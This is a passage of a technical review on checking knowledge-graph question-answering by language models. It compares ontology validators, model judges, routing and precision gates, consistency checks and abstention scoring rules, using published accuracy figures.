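| Data-derived ontology | 3 of 43 | 1 of 101 | +2 |
| Model acting as judge | 40 of 211 | 83 of 463 | −43 |

The net gain of 23 correct answers (28 fixes minus five corruptions) over 4,410 attempts is about half a percentage point. For individual models, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +1.0 points. McNemar's test gives p < 0.0001, which overstates the evidence because the three attempts at each question are not independent. Even so, the small gain is probably real.

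These rates can go into the net-effect formula for Qwen3.8, which started at 80.8% accuracy:

change = (0.192 × 0.189 × 0.283) − (0.808 × 0.168 × 0.010) ≈ +0.9 points

The measured change was +0.8. The match is slightly lucky, because the formula uses rates pooled across all seven models. Qwen3.8's errors were harder to catch than average, and its own catch rate of 13.2% would give a prediction of about +0.6. On 630 attempts, the measured change and the two predictions differ by at most two answers.

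The corruption rate matters most in this calculation. At 1.0%, the break-even accuracy is about 97%, so even this poor detector should help most reasoners a little. The reasoner could query the graph again during the retry, which probably helped it confirm correct first answers.

Nearly all the benefit seems to have come from the second attempt, and very little from the check's choice of which answers to retry. If the check had flagged the same number of answers at random, and the retries had fixed the same share of wrong answers and corrupted the same share of right ones, the net gain would have been about 20 answers instead of 23. This estimate could be wrong, because errors that break an ontology rule may be easier to fix than others. Retrying a random sample would settle the question, but the researchers published no such result.

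The researchers tested whether the reasoner needs to know what the check found. The specific message, which named the broken rule, fixed eight more answers than the plain request to re-check but also corrupted four more. With the models weighted equally, its advantage was 0.2 points per flagged answer, with an interval from −3.2 to 3.1. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration, but it gives developers little reason to spend time writing detailed error messages.

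A retry also takes much more computation than the check that triggers it. After a curated flag, the median retry used about 66,000 tokens and took 46 seconds. The system made about 25 retries for every extra correct answer, so each one gained probably required well over 1.5 million tokens.

Model-written ontologies had less predictable effects. Retries based on the first two versions made 24.2% and 12.7% of the flagged correct answers wrong, and each version lowered the number of correct answers by about 18 overall. The third version, which flagged the most answers, raised the number by about 28. A developer who asked a model for one ontology could have got any of these results, and would need a test set with known answers to find out which one.

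Combining the curated and data-derived checks did not help either. The combination caught three more wrong answers than the curated check alone, but it also flagged 28 more correct ones.

### A better detector that made the answers worse

The researchers also used the reasoner's own model to judge whether each answer was right, given the question, the query and the results. It caught 40.3% of the wrong answers and flagged 16.2% of the correct ones. The curated check had about the same false-alarm rate but caught less than half as many wrong answers. Of the answers the model flagged, 31.3% were wrong, 15.8 percentage points more than with random flagging. Because it was given the question, it also caught errors that no type rule covers. On the damaged queries, Sonnet and Haiku as judges caught all 41 changes of meaning they examined.

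Yet acting on the judge's flags lowered accuracy. When the judge flagged an answer, the reasoner received the judge's reason and tried again. These retries corrected 40 wrong answers but made 83 correct ones wrong.

Hegde's threshold for useful flags explains the reversal. With the curated check, corruption was so rare that acting on flags helps as long as about 4% of them are right. The judge's retries corrupted 18% of the correct answers it flagged and fixed only 19% of the wrong ones, so acting on its flags helps only if about 49% of them are right, and the judge fell well short of that.

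The reason the judge's flags led to so many corruptions is less clear. The judge's reasons may have been harder to dismiss. When a flag says that a relation is undeclared, the reasoner can rerun the query and confirm that it works. If the judge wrongly flags a query as not matching the question's meaning, running another query won't show whether the judge is right. Following the judge's flags with a plain request to re-check, without giving the reason, would have helped separate the effect of the reason from that of the flag, but the study doesn't report that combination.

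Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorLLM*, found a similar problem with SQL. When a model receives a false report of an error, it tends to change the query anyway. As a result, some repair methods help a weak system but harm a strong one. On the BIRD database questions, the SHARE method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.9% to 64.1% but lowered a stronger system's accuracy from 71.4% to 66.1%. Hong and colleagues trained a separate model to detect errors before attempting any repair, which raised the stronger system's accuracy to 72.3%.

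### Retesting two published validators

Orzechowski and colleagues also ran the Ontology-based Query Check on the reasoners' answers, using Allemang and Sequeda's published rules. Together, the eight rules flagged 87.8% of the wrong answers and 90.2% of the correct ones, so the check did not distinguish between the two.

The two output rules, which flag identifiers in the result, are probably the cause. In the UniProt study, the reasoners included identifiers in their answers, so a correct query would often break these rules. With only the six rules about the body of the query, the check caught 34.8% of wrong answers and flagged 22.1% of correct ones. Its flags were right 22.3% of the time, or 6.9 points more often than random flags. This is better than the study's own curated check.

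The retest measured only detection, so it doesn't directly contradict the accuracy gain that Allemang and Sequeda reported with GPT-4 on insurance questions. GPT-4 wrote each query in a single attempt, and often reversed relations or skipped steps. The newer reasoners could run a query, look at the results and correct such mistakes before submitting an answer, which leaves fewer of the errors the rules were designed to catch.

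The other published validator comes from *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025), a system that answers questions about several biology databases. The validator compares each triple in a query with a schema derived from the data. If a query includes a label for a kind of entity that has none, the validator reports the error and suggests relations that do exist. The model can then revise the query, usually up to three times.

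Smeros and colleagues found that their system did worse without this validation step. In the UniProt study, however, the validator flagged 5.5% of the wrong answers and 6.5% of the correct ones, which is no better than random. Retries based on its flags fixed two answers and corrupted one. The two results may be compatible, because the original validation step also reports syntax errors and execution failures. That information helps a system that writes a query without running it, but the reasoners in the UniProt study already had it.

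### Why correct answers were flagged and wrong ones passed

Two annotators examined 32 correct answers that the curated check had flagged across UniProt and three other graphs. Both attributed 17 of the flags to a class or relation that the graph uses but the ontology never declares. Both attributed another 11 to the closed-world reading, under which the check flags an answer when the data omits a type that software could infer from the ontology. They disagreed on the cause of the remaining four.

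Switching on the curated ontology's rules in stages gives a similar picture on UniProt:

| Rules in use | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership only | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Plus domain and range | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Plus the requirement to declare every term | 18.9% | 16.8% |

Class rules raise few false alarms, but they catch few wrong answers. The domain and range rules, which are the core of most ontology checks, flagged correct answers as often as wrong ones. The rule about undeclared terms added about as many false alarms as the domain and range rules, but also more than half of the catches. The curated ontology also lists pairs of classes that can't overlap, but these added no new flags.

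Even ontologies curated by experts can fail to match their data. UniProt's ontology declares the values of the relation `up:maximum` to be decimal numbers, but all 139 are whole numbers. The ontology for Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four relations that the graph uses at least 15,000 times each. Such gaps do little harm when people use the ontology as documentation, but a strict check will flag every correct answer that uses an omitted relation. Publishers could find most of these gaps by comparing the ontology with a summary generated from the data before each release.

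The missed errors have different causes. The annotators studied 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged and agreed that 21 followed the wrong path through the graph and 13 used the wrong filter or scope. For example, a query for all human enzymes is valid even if the question was about enzymes in the liver. The annotators judged that type rules would have caught almost none of these errors, even with a perfect ontology. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) makes the general point that neither a schema check nor a successful run can identify which meaning of an ambiguous question the user intended.

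The artificial faults support this explanation. The curated, data-derived and masked ontologies caught none of the changes of meaning. They caught between 0% and 5.8% of the faults that swapped one entity for another of the same type, such as one protein for another.

### Showing the ontology to the reasoner first

The same ontology can go into the prompt before the reasoner answers. The table compares the two uses. The first three numeric columns give accuracy without any check, and the last gives the change in points from curated flags and retries when the prompt contains no ontology.

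| Reasoner | No ontology | Curated in prompt | Data-derived in prompt | Change from curated check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 96.0% | +0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% | +0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% | +1.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% | +1.0 |
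| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% | −0.2 |

Averaged over the seven models, putting the data-derived ontology in the prompt raised accuracy by 7.3 points, and putting the curated one there raised it by 5.2. Checking answers against the curated ontology raised it by 0.5. Much of the difference comes from Gemma, whose accuracy rose from 15.7% to 52.7% with the data-derived ontology in the prompt and to 44.4% with the curated one. Without Gemma, the average gains from the prompt are 2.3 and 1.3 points, still larger than the gain from checking. The strongest models showed no clear gain from either the prompt or the check, and Haiku did slightly worse with an ontology in its prompt.

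The published rates imply that, without an ontology, Gemma gave a checkable answer in only about 195 of its 630 attempts. No validator can correct an answer that the model never gives, but a description of the graph can help the model write a query. *AutoSchema* (2026) cites a similar result, that schema descriptions in the prompt were a main source of the gain for TogoMCP, a system that connects language models to dozens of life-science graphs.

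In the preregistered comparison, models scored 2.1 points higher with the data-derived ontology in the prompt than with the curated one (interval 0.9 to 3.4). This difference did not hold on Rhea, where the data-derived ontology was better only for Gemma and Qwen3-Coder.

The check was less useful when the same ontology was also in the prompt. The curated check caught 14.3 points fewer of the remaining wrong answers when the prompt contained the curated ontology than when it contained the data-derived one, probably because the reasoner had already avoided the mistakes that the curated rules can detect. With the data-derived ontology in the prompt and the curated one as the check, a retry raised average accuracy on UniProt by 1.0 point.

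### Questions that biologists wrote

Questions made from templates may be more uniform than those people ask. For a harder test, the researchers used the collection from *A large collection of bioinformatics question-query pairs over federated knowledge graphs* (Bolleman, Emonet and colleagues, 2024). Research groups at the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics had written its more than 1,000 questions over several years to show users what their databases can answer. The queries for most of the databases average around six triple patterns, while those in other large collections mostly have three or fewer.

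Sonnet answered 11.8% of the 170 UniProt questions correctly, compared with 95.6% of the generated ones. Qwen3.8 answered 9.0% of the UniProt questions correctly. The real gap in ability may be smaller because the scoring required an exact match and questions written by people don't always specify which details to return. Smeros and colleagues, who gave credit for partly correct results and supplied example queries, reported an average score of 0.41 out of 1 on similar UniProt questions.

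With so many wrong answers, the curated check looked better. It caught 34.3% of Sonnet's errors and flagged 11.7% of its correct answers, and its flags were right 8.7 points more often than random ones (interval 1.9 to 15.5). The judge caught 53.2% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 8.3%. The data-derived check, which was the more reliable one on generated questions, caught less than 1%. The false-alarm rates are rough because Sonnet gave so few correct answers.

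On 101 questions about Rhea, the curated check flagged 41.8% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 41.7% of its correct ones, which is no better than flagging answers at random. The benefit on UniProt therefore depended on the ontology as well as the difficulty of the questions.

### The same checks on other graphs

The exploratory tests covered four more graphs. One was a copy of Rhea with meaningless names in place of its identifiers and labels. Another described a company's business, and the last was a private graph with nearly a billion triples. These are Sonnet's results on generated questions:

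| Graph | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged, curated | Correct answers flagged, data-derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniProt | 95.6% | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Rhea | 96.0% | 63.0% | 2.1% |
| Rhea, masked | 68.3% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| Corporate | 99.4% | 24.8% | 0.5% |
| Private | 100% | 71.1% | 1.6% |

The curated check worked best on UniProt and raised more false alarms on every other graph. The data-derived check flagged almost no correct answers on any graph. But it also caught almost none of the errors on the graphs other than UniProt, so its low false-alarm rate is not evidence that it would help.

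On the private graph, 94.2% of the triples used a different identifier from the one in the ontology, mostly because someone had renamed a term. An expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the names in the data. Before the matching, the check wrongly flagged between 56.3% and 72.8% of the correct answers, depending on the model. Afterwards, it flagged between 69.7% and 85.1%. The check may have begun applying more of the ontology's rules, including rules that the data did not follow.

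Results on the masked copy of Rhea suggest that the high scores elsewhere depend partly on recognisable names. Masking the names lowered Sonnet's accuracy by 28 points and Qwen3.8's by 62. Some of that drop must come from losing self-explanatory names and some from losing material the models had memorised, but the test can't separate the two effects.

The low corruption rate on UniProt may not hold elsewhere either. When Qwen3.8 had the data-derived ontology in its prompt and its answers were checked against the curated one, retries lowered its accuracy on the corporate graph by 3.8 points. Without an ontology in the prompt, it had answered 94.3% of those questions correctly, and the curated check had flagged 25.9% of the correct answers. If the check flagged a similar share with the data-derived ontology in the prompt, retries must have made at least 15% of the flagged correct answers wrong,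 compared with 1% on UniProt.

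## Replacing the model's answer or declining to answer

A retry leaves the final answer to the reasoner, which may keep a wrong answer despite a correct warning or change a right answer because of a false one. In another design, the system also gets an answer from the graph, then uses a fixed rule outside the model to decide whether to return that answer, the model's answer or no answer.

In *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn questions into Wikidata queries. If a query returned nothing, the user got a guess from GPT-3, labelled as a guess. Newer systems also try the graph first. *KG2Code* (2026) has a model write a program that finds the answer in the graph, and uses the answer in the program's comments if the program fails to run. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large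 Language Models* (2026) lets the model answer from memory when the system can't complete a path through the graph.

In these systems the fallback starts only when the lookup fails, so it doesn't help when a query runs but doesn't match what the question meant. Xu and colleagues' system showed users its interpretation of the question, so they could reject the answer and see GPT-3's guess. A gate is meant to automate that decision.

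### How the graph derives an answer

Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested such gates in *Less but Sufficient* on several question sets, including WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions. They did not train the reasoner, but their system uses training questions with correct queries to learn which relations a question asks for.

For the question "who did vladimir lenin marry?", it works like this:

1. The system removes Lenin's name and finds the ten training questions closest in meaning.
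2. Each of them votes for the chain of relations in its own query, and closer questions get more weight. The chain `spouse_s`, `spouse` wins with 89% of the vote. Its first relation leads from a person to a marriage record, and its second leads from the record to the partners.
3. The system follows this chain through Freebase from Lenin and reaches Nadezhda Krupskaya, the "derived answer".
4. The facts along the way form a short context, which the language model reads before it gives its own answer.

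The similar questions can also vote for constraints, such as "male" when a question asks about a brother.

The derivability check tests whether an answer follows from the context. On WebQSP, a question passes when the winning chain has at least 60% of the vote, the system can test every constraint the voters agreed on, and at least one entity satisfies them all. Lenin's question passes. For ComplexWebQuestions, the system uses 20 similar questions and requires 80% of the vote.

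A separate consistency check looks for facts in the context that contradict each other, for example that Anna is Mary's mother and that Anna is Mary's sister. The two gates below don't use this check.

### The routing gate and the precision gate

The routing gate selects either the derived answer or the model's own, so the system always answers. Jwa and colleagues compared 43 candidate rules on validation questions, which are set aside for such choices. They chose "the derivability check passes, or there are at most 20 derived answers" for WebQSP and "there is exactly one derived answer" for ComplexWebQuestions.

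The precision gate never uses the model's answer. It returns the derived answer if the derivability check passes and there is exactly one derived answer. Otherwise, the system abstains.

The table shows how often each rule passed on questions that were not used to design it, and how often the derived answer was right when it did. An answer counts as right only if it lists every correct entity and no others.

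| Rule | WebQSP: passed | WebQSP: right | ComplexWebQuestions: passed | ComplexWebQuestions: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivability check | 44.4% | 81.5% | 9.7% | 62.1% |
| Routing gate | 85.4% | 66.0% | 22.6% | 69.0% |
| Precision gate | 17.6% | 89.8% | 4.9% | 95.9% |

The precision gate's results come from small samples, with 79 of 88 answers right on WebQSP and 70 of 73 on ComplexWebQuestions. The confidence intervals are therefore wide, from 81.7% to 94.5% on WebQSP and from 87.0% to 100% on ComplexWebQuestions.

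The gate also picks questions that strong models usually get right. On the questions it picked from the WebQSP test set, the gate was right 91.3% of the time and GPT-5 with reasoning was right 90.6% of the time. For a developer with a strong model, the gate's main benefit is to identify answers that are probably safe and supply them without calling the model.

### Why the plan came before the questions

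Jwa and colleagues defined the 43 candidate rules after comparing gates on the test questions. They gave the precision gate its name after seeing that 96.4% of the answers it returned on the ComplexWebQuestions test set were correct. The scores on the test questions could therefore be partly due to luck.

To find out how much was luck, they recorded a plan on 7 October 2026 that fixed the gates, four predictions and the statistical tests. After that, they selected 500 questions from WebQSP and 1,501 from ComplexWebQuestions that they had never used for evaluation. They removed these questions and their near-duplicates from the training questions used for voting.

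The precision gate was right more than 80% of the time on both sets, as required. Its accuracy was 1.5 points below the test result on WebQSP and 0.5 points below on ComplexWebQuestions, so luck played little part. The plan's prediction that routing would improve all seven open models was partly wrong. Another prediction was that the chosen routing gates would do better than routing on the derivability check alone. This held on ComplexWebQuestions, with a gain of 2.6 points, but not clearly on WebQSP, where the gain was 0.3 points.

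The new questions still came from the same two collections, so they resemble the training questions used in the vote. On the WebQSP test set, 63 questions needed a chain of relations that no training question had used. The derivability check passed four of them, and all four derived answers were wrong.

### Routing by strength of model

Routing changes the result only on questions that pass the gate. Its effect is therefore:

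change in accuracy = share of questions that pass × (accuracy of derived answers on them − accuracy of the model on them)

The stronger the model, the less the derived answers can improve on its own. On the new questions, routing raised the accuracy of the four smaller open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) by 4.7 to 9.3 points, and changed the accuracy of the three largest (27 to 32 billion) by between −0.8 and +1.4 points.

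For GPT-5 it did harm. On the WebQSP test set, 85.1% of questions passed the gate. The derived answers to those questions were right 65.1% of the time, and GPT-5 without reasoning was right 68.3% of the time:

0.851 × (65.1 − 68.3) ≈ −2.7 points

With reasoning, GPT-5 got 69.8% of them right, and routing cost it 4.0 points.

The validation results had given no useful warning for GPT-5 without reasoning. On the 199 validation questions that passed the gate, the derived answers were right 136 times and GPT-5's answers 135 times, so the procedure chose routing because of a one-question difference. With a result this close, a developer should probably keep the model's answer, at least until a larger sample shows a difference.

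Derived answers can still beat a strong model when the questions are predictable. The questions in PathQuestion and MetaQA are written from templates, so the same words nearly always refer to the same relation. On these datasets, the derived answers that passed were right at least 96% of the time. Routing raised the score of GPT-5 with reasoning from 91.2% to 94.5% on PathQuestion, and from 97.0% to 99.9% on MetaQA with the more accurate of two ways to predict relations.

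These comparisons are fairer than most in this field because the model had already read the facts behind the derived answer. On WebQSP, the seven open models averaged 43.9% when they read 100 facts from SubgraphRAG, an existing retrieval system. They averaged 54.1% with the short context, and adding routing raised this to 59.1%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from choosing better facts and a third from replacing answers. The gate mattered little, since using the vote share alone to pick the same number of questions changed the result by less than a point.

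Most of this depends on having training questions with correct queries. When the system instead inferred the chains from the shortest path between question and answer, routing added only 0.4 points. The short context can also lower a strong model's score. On ComplexWebQuestions, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.6% using the short context and 51.2% using SubgraphRAG's 100 facts.

A validator can also send suspect answers back to the reasoner for revision. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a small network to flag individual wrong entities in answers to the same question sets. When the reasoner revised its flagged answers, the share of fully correct answers rose by about 17 points. That gain is much larger than the one from routing, but the reasoner was weak to begin with, and 46% of its test answers on WebQSP were wrong. The gain also includes whatever a second attempt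 would have achieved without flags. The network needs new training data for each reasoner and retrieval method.

### Why a passing check is not proof

The derivability check can confirm that the predicted relations lead to an answer, but not that they are the relations the user was asking for.

On the WebQSP test set, 743 answers passed and 158 of them were wrong. In 55 of these, the system had followed a chain of relations that did not match any reference query. In the other 103, the chain was right but the system returned the wrong set of answers, usually one that was too large. The system had missed a constraint in 63 cases, and 38 of those involved a date, an ordering or the word "now". The researchers' copy of Freebase has no dates, so a question about a country's current president could return every president on record.

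Some of the 158 may be errors in the reference answers, but probably too few to change the overall result. Jwa and colleagues recommend telling users that the answer follows from the predicted relations, and not calling it verified.

*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) points out that a measure of how well the graph supports an answer is not a probability that the answer is true. The measure becomes useful for deciding when to abstain only after someone has compared it with real outcomes, as Jwa and colleagues did for their gates.

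### Why the consistency check needs a second path

The derivability check also does not detect contradictions, which the consistency check is meant to catch. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relations, the derivability check passed 99.9% of contexts to which the researchers had added a contradictory fact.

The check compares a fact with what the other facts imply about the same two entities. If the context includes the fact that Anna is Mary's mother, but another fact makes them sisters, the two can't both be true. If there are no written rules about families, the check learns such patterns by taking random walks through the graph and counting which relations connect the two ends of each path. People joined by a "sister" fact are often siblings and never parent and child, so a "mother" fact between them looks suspicious.

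This works only if a second path joins the two entities. If a context contains *Bram Stoker, place of birth, Dublin* and no other link between Stoker and Dublin, the check has nothing to compare the triple with. In the short contexts for WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, only 451 of 17,881 facts between named entities (2.5%) had a second path. A simpler rule, which flags a person with two birthplaces, applied to another 2.2% but never found a conflict.

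The check detected 83% to 100% of the contradictions that researchers deliberately added to the contexts. But most of those additions created the second path that the check requires, and real errors seldom do.

The check's low overall false-alarm rate is misleading for a similar reason. The researchers set the threshold so that the check would flag 1% of contexts known to be consistent. Most of these consistent contexts had no second path, and the check flagged none of those. It flagged ten of the 37 WebQSP contexts that had one.

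Larger contexts contain more second paths. Of the 100-fact contexts from SubgraphRAG, 92.7% had at least one fact with a second path. But when the researchers added a reversed fact to each of 165 such contexts, the check caught only 1.2% of the reversed facts.

The researchers also looked at errors already in Freebase. Language models compared its facts with Wikidata and judged 25 to be wrong. The researchers then built denser contexts around these facts and around correct ones, so that nearly all had a second path. The check flagged every wrong fact it could assess, but also 99.4% of the correct ones.

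Its suspicion score had an AUC of 0.52. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong fact is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The sample is small and the labels came from language models, but a second set of labels from GPT-5 gave almost the same result.

### False facts that escape both checks

Because the derived answer comes straight from the graph, it repeats the graph's mistakes. To measure this, Jwa and colleagues changed a fact needed for each question before the system selected its context. They replaced the fact's object on WebQSP and PathQuestion, which is like changing Stoker's birthplace to Cork, and the relation on CLUTRR.

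| Question set | Questions where the false fact led to an undetected wrong answer |
|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 97.9% |
| WebQSP | 43.1% |
| PathQuestion | 41.1% |

On the other questions, the system left out the false fact, found no answer, gave the right answer anyway or, very rarely, detected the error. Of the 1,132 false facts placed in the WebQSP graphs, the consistency check flagged two in contexts that had passed the derivability check.

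Replacing a true fact with a false one removes the original, so the context still looks complete and consistent. Adding a false fact next to the true one is easier to detect. When the researchers gave a WebQSP entity a second value for a relation that should have only one, the check caught 63.9% of cases.

### Simpler signals for the same decision

On ComplexWebQuestions, the number of derived answers predicted wrong answers better than the derivability check did. Among the 417 test questions that passed the check, the system was wrong on 3.6% of those with a single derived answer and 86.5% of those with two or more. These questions often add a condition that narrows a list to one entity, so a longer list probably means that the system missed the condition. If the system had instead answered the same number of questions by choosing those with the shortest lists, 14.1% of its answers would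 have been wrong, compared with 48.0% for the check. On WebQSP, the check did slightly better than the vote share alone, with 21.3% wrong answers compared with 23.8%.

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a commercial system for querying ordinary databases and found a similar problem. The system's gate used a score that combined checks on tables, joins, cited numbers and unsupported claims with the agreement among five answers to the same question. The designers had set the weights and thresholds by judgement. On the BIRD questions, the gate withheld 35.7% of correct answers.

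Nearly all the useful information came from the agreement among the five answers. The formula lost much of it because it took the lower of the agreement and a checklist score, which fell to zero after any unsupported claim, even one in the commentary. Venkat and Anjali wrote a new rule that shows an answer without a warning if at least four of the five agree and no check finds a problem. They finalized the rule before generating any answers for Spider, another set of database questions.

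On Spider, the old gate withheld 49.0% of correct answers and the new one withheld 8.8%. Of the answers that the new gate showed without a warning, 95.7% were right, compared with 92.6% of all answers. Agreement alone separated right from wrong answers about as well as the full rule did (AUC 0.749 for agreement and 0.725 for the full rule, a difference within the margin of error). The exact figures are uncertain because a language model judged which answers were correct. Still, developers should test a gate against plain agreement before adding more checks.

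A system can also use the structure of its evidence to decide whether to answer. Goswami (2026), in *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?*, measures how strongly the facts behind an answer are linked to facts that the system retrieved but did not use. The strictest gate based on this measure let the system answer only when there were no such links. On 400 multi-step questions, the system answered 71 with this gate, all correctly, compared with an accuracy of between 42% and 70% without it. A perfect score on 71 questions is still compatible with an error rate of about 4%. On other question sets, the signal's usefulness varied with how the graph was built.

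### When fewer answers are worth having

As with any filter, the value of a gate depends on the cost of a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention earns zero, answering pays when the probability p of being right is high enough:

p > L / (1 + L)

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses L = 4 to test assistants that answer from a collection of documents, so answering beats abstaining only when the system is more than 80% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the rule creates an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right. Testing a gate on new questions provides an estimate of that chance. On WebQSP, the precision gate gave 79 right answers and nine wrong ones, so using it beats abstaining on everything as long as a wrong answer loses fewer than about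 8.8 points. At the low end of the confidence interval, the limit is about 4.5.

The next table applies the rule to the WebQSP test set, using the published accuracy figures. Scores are per 100 questions.

| Policy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning answers everything | 64 | 29 | −78 | −256 |
| Derived answer if the derivability check passes | 36 | 26 | −3 | −51 |
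| Derived answer if the precision gate passes | 17 | 16 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5's answer if the precision gate passes | 17 | 15 | 10 | 1 |

GPT-5 is the best choice when wrong answers lose few points. The derivability check becomes better than GPT-5 when a wrong answer loses a little more than one point, and the precision gate becomes the best choice at about 2.3 points. The last two rows are nearly equal, so the benefit comes from choosing which questions to answer, and it hardly matters whether GPT-5 or the graph answers them.

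The table puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage because it counts an incomplete list as a wrong answer and the prompt required GPT-5 to answer every question. A model might do better, even without a graph, if it could decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked several models each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withheld the answer if the model judged its two responses inconsistent. For GPT-5, this lowered the share of right answers from 49% to 42%, but raised the score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. Those figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. This consistency check is a simple baseline that a graph-based gate should have to beat.

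Large gains under such a rule can come from declining to answer alone, as with the query filter that rejected nearly everything. On the new ComplexWebQuestions items, Jwa and colleagues let each open model use whichever policy had scored best on validation questions at L = 1. Scores rose by 31 to 75 points per 100 questions over answering everything. But when the seven models answered everything, they averaged only 27.3% correct on the test set, a score of about −45, so never answering would have gained about 45 points on average.

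Some scoring rules give credit for abstaining when there is no answer to find. The rule in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which covers questions about medical records, gives a full point for refusing a question the database can't answer and nothing for refusing an answerable one. Such a rule would matter on ComplexWebQuestions, where the graph contains no route to a correct answer for 19.3% of the test questions.

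The choice also depends on what happens to the questions the system declines to answer. The precision gate leaves about 82% of WebQSP questions and 95% of ComplexWebQuestions questions unanswered, which is too many for a system that works alone. It makes more sense as a first stage, with a person or a stronger model handling the rest. If mistakes are tolerable, the system can also show the model's answers to those questions and mark them as unverified, much as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-3's guesses.

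## Whether the validator should be a second model

A gate follows a fixed rule, but a developer can also have a second language model review the answer. The reviewer adds its own judgement and, if it can look things up, outside knowledge. KGR added outside knowledge but used the same model for every role. When a pipeline adds both a second model and outside knowledge, a higher score doesn't show which of them helped.

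### A second opinion without new facts

*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) tests a second model that has no knowledge graph. Two models solve the same reasoning problem independently. A separate verifier model accepts the result if both reached the same correct conclusion and rejects it otherwise.

The "acceptance rate" was 48.7% for a single model and 47.4% with cross-model verification. The two figures appear to measure different things, so the lower one may not indicate a loss of accuracy. The 48.7% is the share of one model's answers that matched the reference answers, while the 47.4% seems to be the share of problems on which the verifier accepted the two models' agreement. The method only filters answers, so it can't raise the number of correct ones.

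The paper recommends using the method to estimate confidence because the acceptance rate came close to the true accuracy, and a developer can calculate it without reference answers. In finance, healthcare or law, a person could review the answers the verifier rejects.

Two similar totals are weak evidence for this use. Out of 1,000 problems, the rates correspond to 487 correct answers and 474 accepted ones. All the accepted answers could be correct, but a verifier that accepted 474 answers at random would produce the same total with only about 231 correct. The paper doesn't report how many accepted answers were correct, which users need to know if they have to trust them.

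The paper also tested two methods that don't need a second reasoner. When a model criticised and revised its own answers, its accuracy rose from 47.2% to 50.6%. A majority vote over six varied answers scored 64.9%, compared with 56.2% when the model always chose the most likely next word. The starting points differ, so these figures don't give a fair ranking of the methods.

### When both models make the same mistake

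Agreement between two models is good evidence that an answer is correct only if the models seldom make the same mistake. Suppose the reasoner and a second model each get 80% of four-option questions right, and the system flags every disagreement. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the second model repeats the reasoner's wrong answer only about 7% of the time, so the system flags about 93% of the reasoner's wrong answers.

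If the second model fails on 60% of the questions that the reasoner gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 87% of those cases, the catch rate falls to 48%. The false-alarm rate also falls, from 20% to 10%, because more of the second model's errors are now on questions that the reasoner also gets wrong.

The 60% is invented, but the 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). It is how often models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

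Choosing a model from another company should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models give the same wrong answers more often when they share a developer or a base architecture, or are similar in size. Accurate models also tend to make the same errors, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as both models improve.

Even models from different companies can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, though, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

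Some pairs of models are much more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. For four example pairs on difficult science questions, this rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A developer with a few hundred labelled questions could make the same measurement before choosing a validator.

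When the reasoner reviews its own work, agreement may only show that it misunderstands something consistently. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models apply a concept the same way when they write something and when they judge it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to answer it. The more self-consistent models also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. This pattern held only between models; within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

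### Stricter judgement and lost answers

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built validators to screen answers to 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Because these questions have no reference answers, the researchers tested the validators on 500 answers to very hard exam questions and withheld the solutions from them. Only about 13% of the answers were correct.

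Their main validator has three stages. The model infers a question that the answer would fit and compares it with the real one, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It makes each judgement three times, and a single rejection discards the answer.

The published figures imply these rates:

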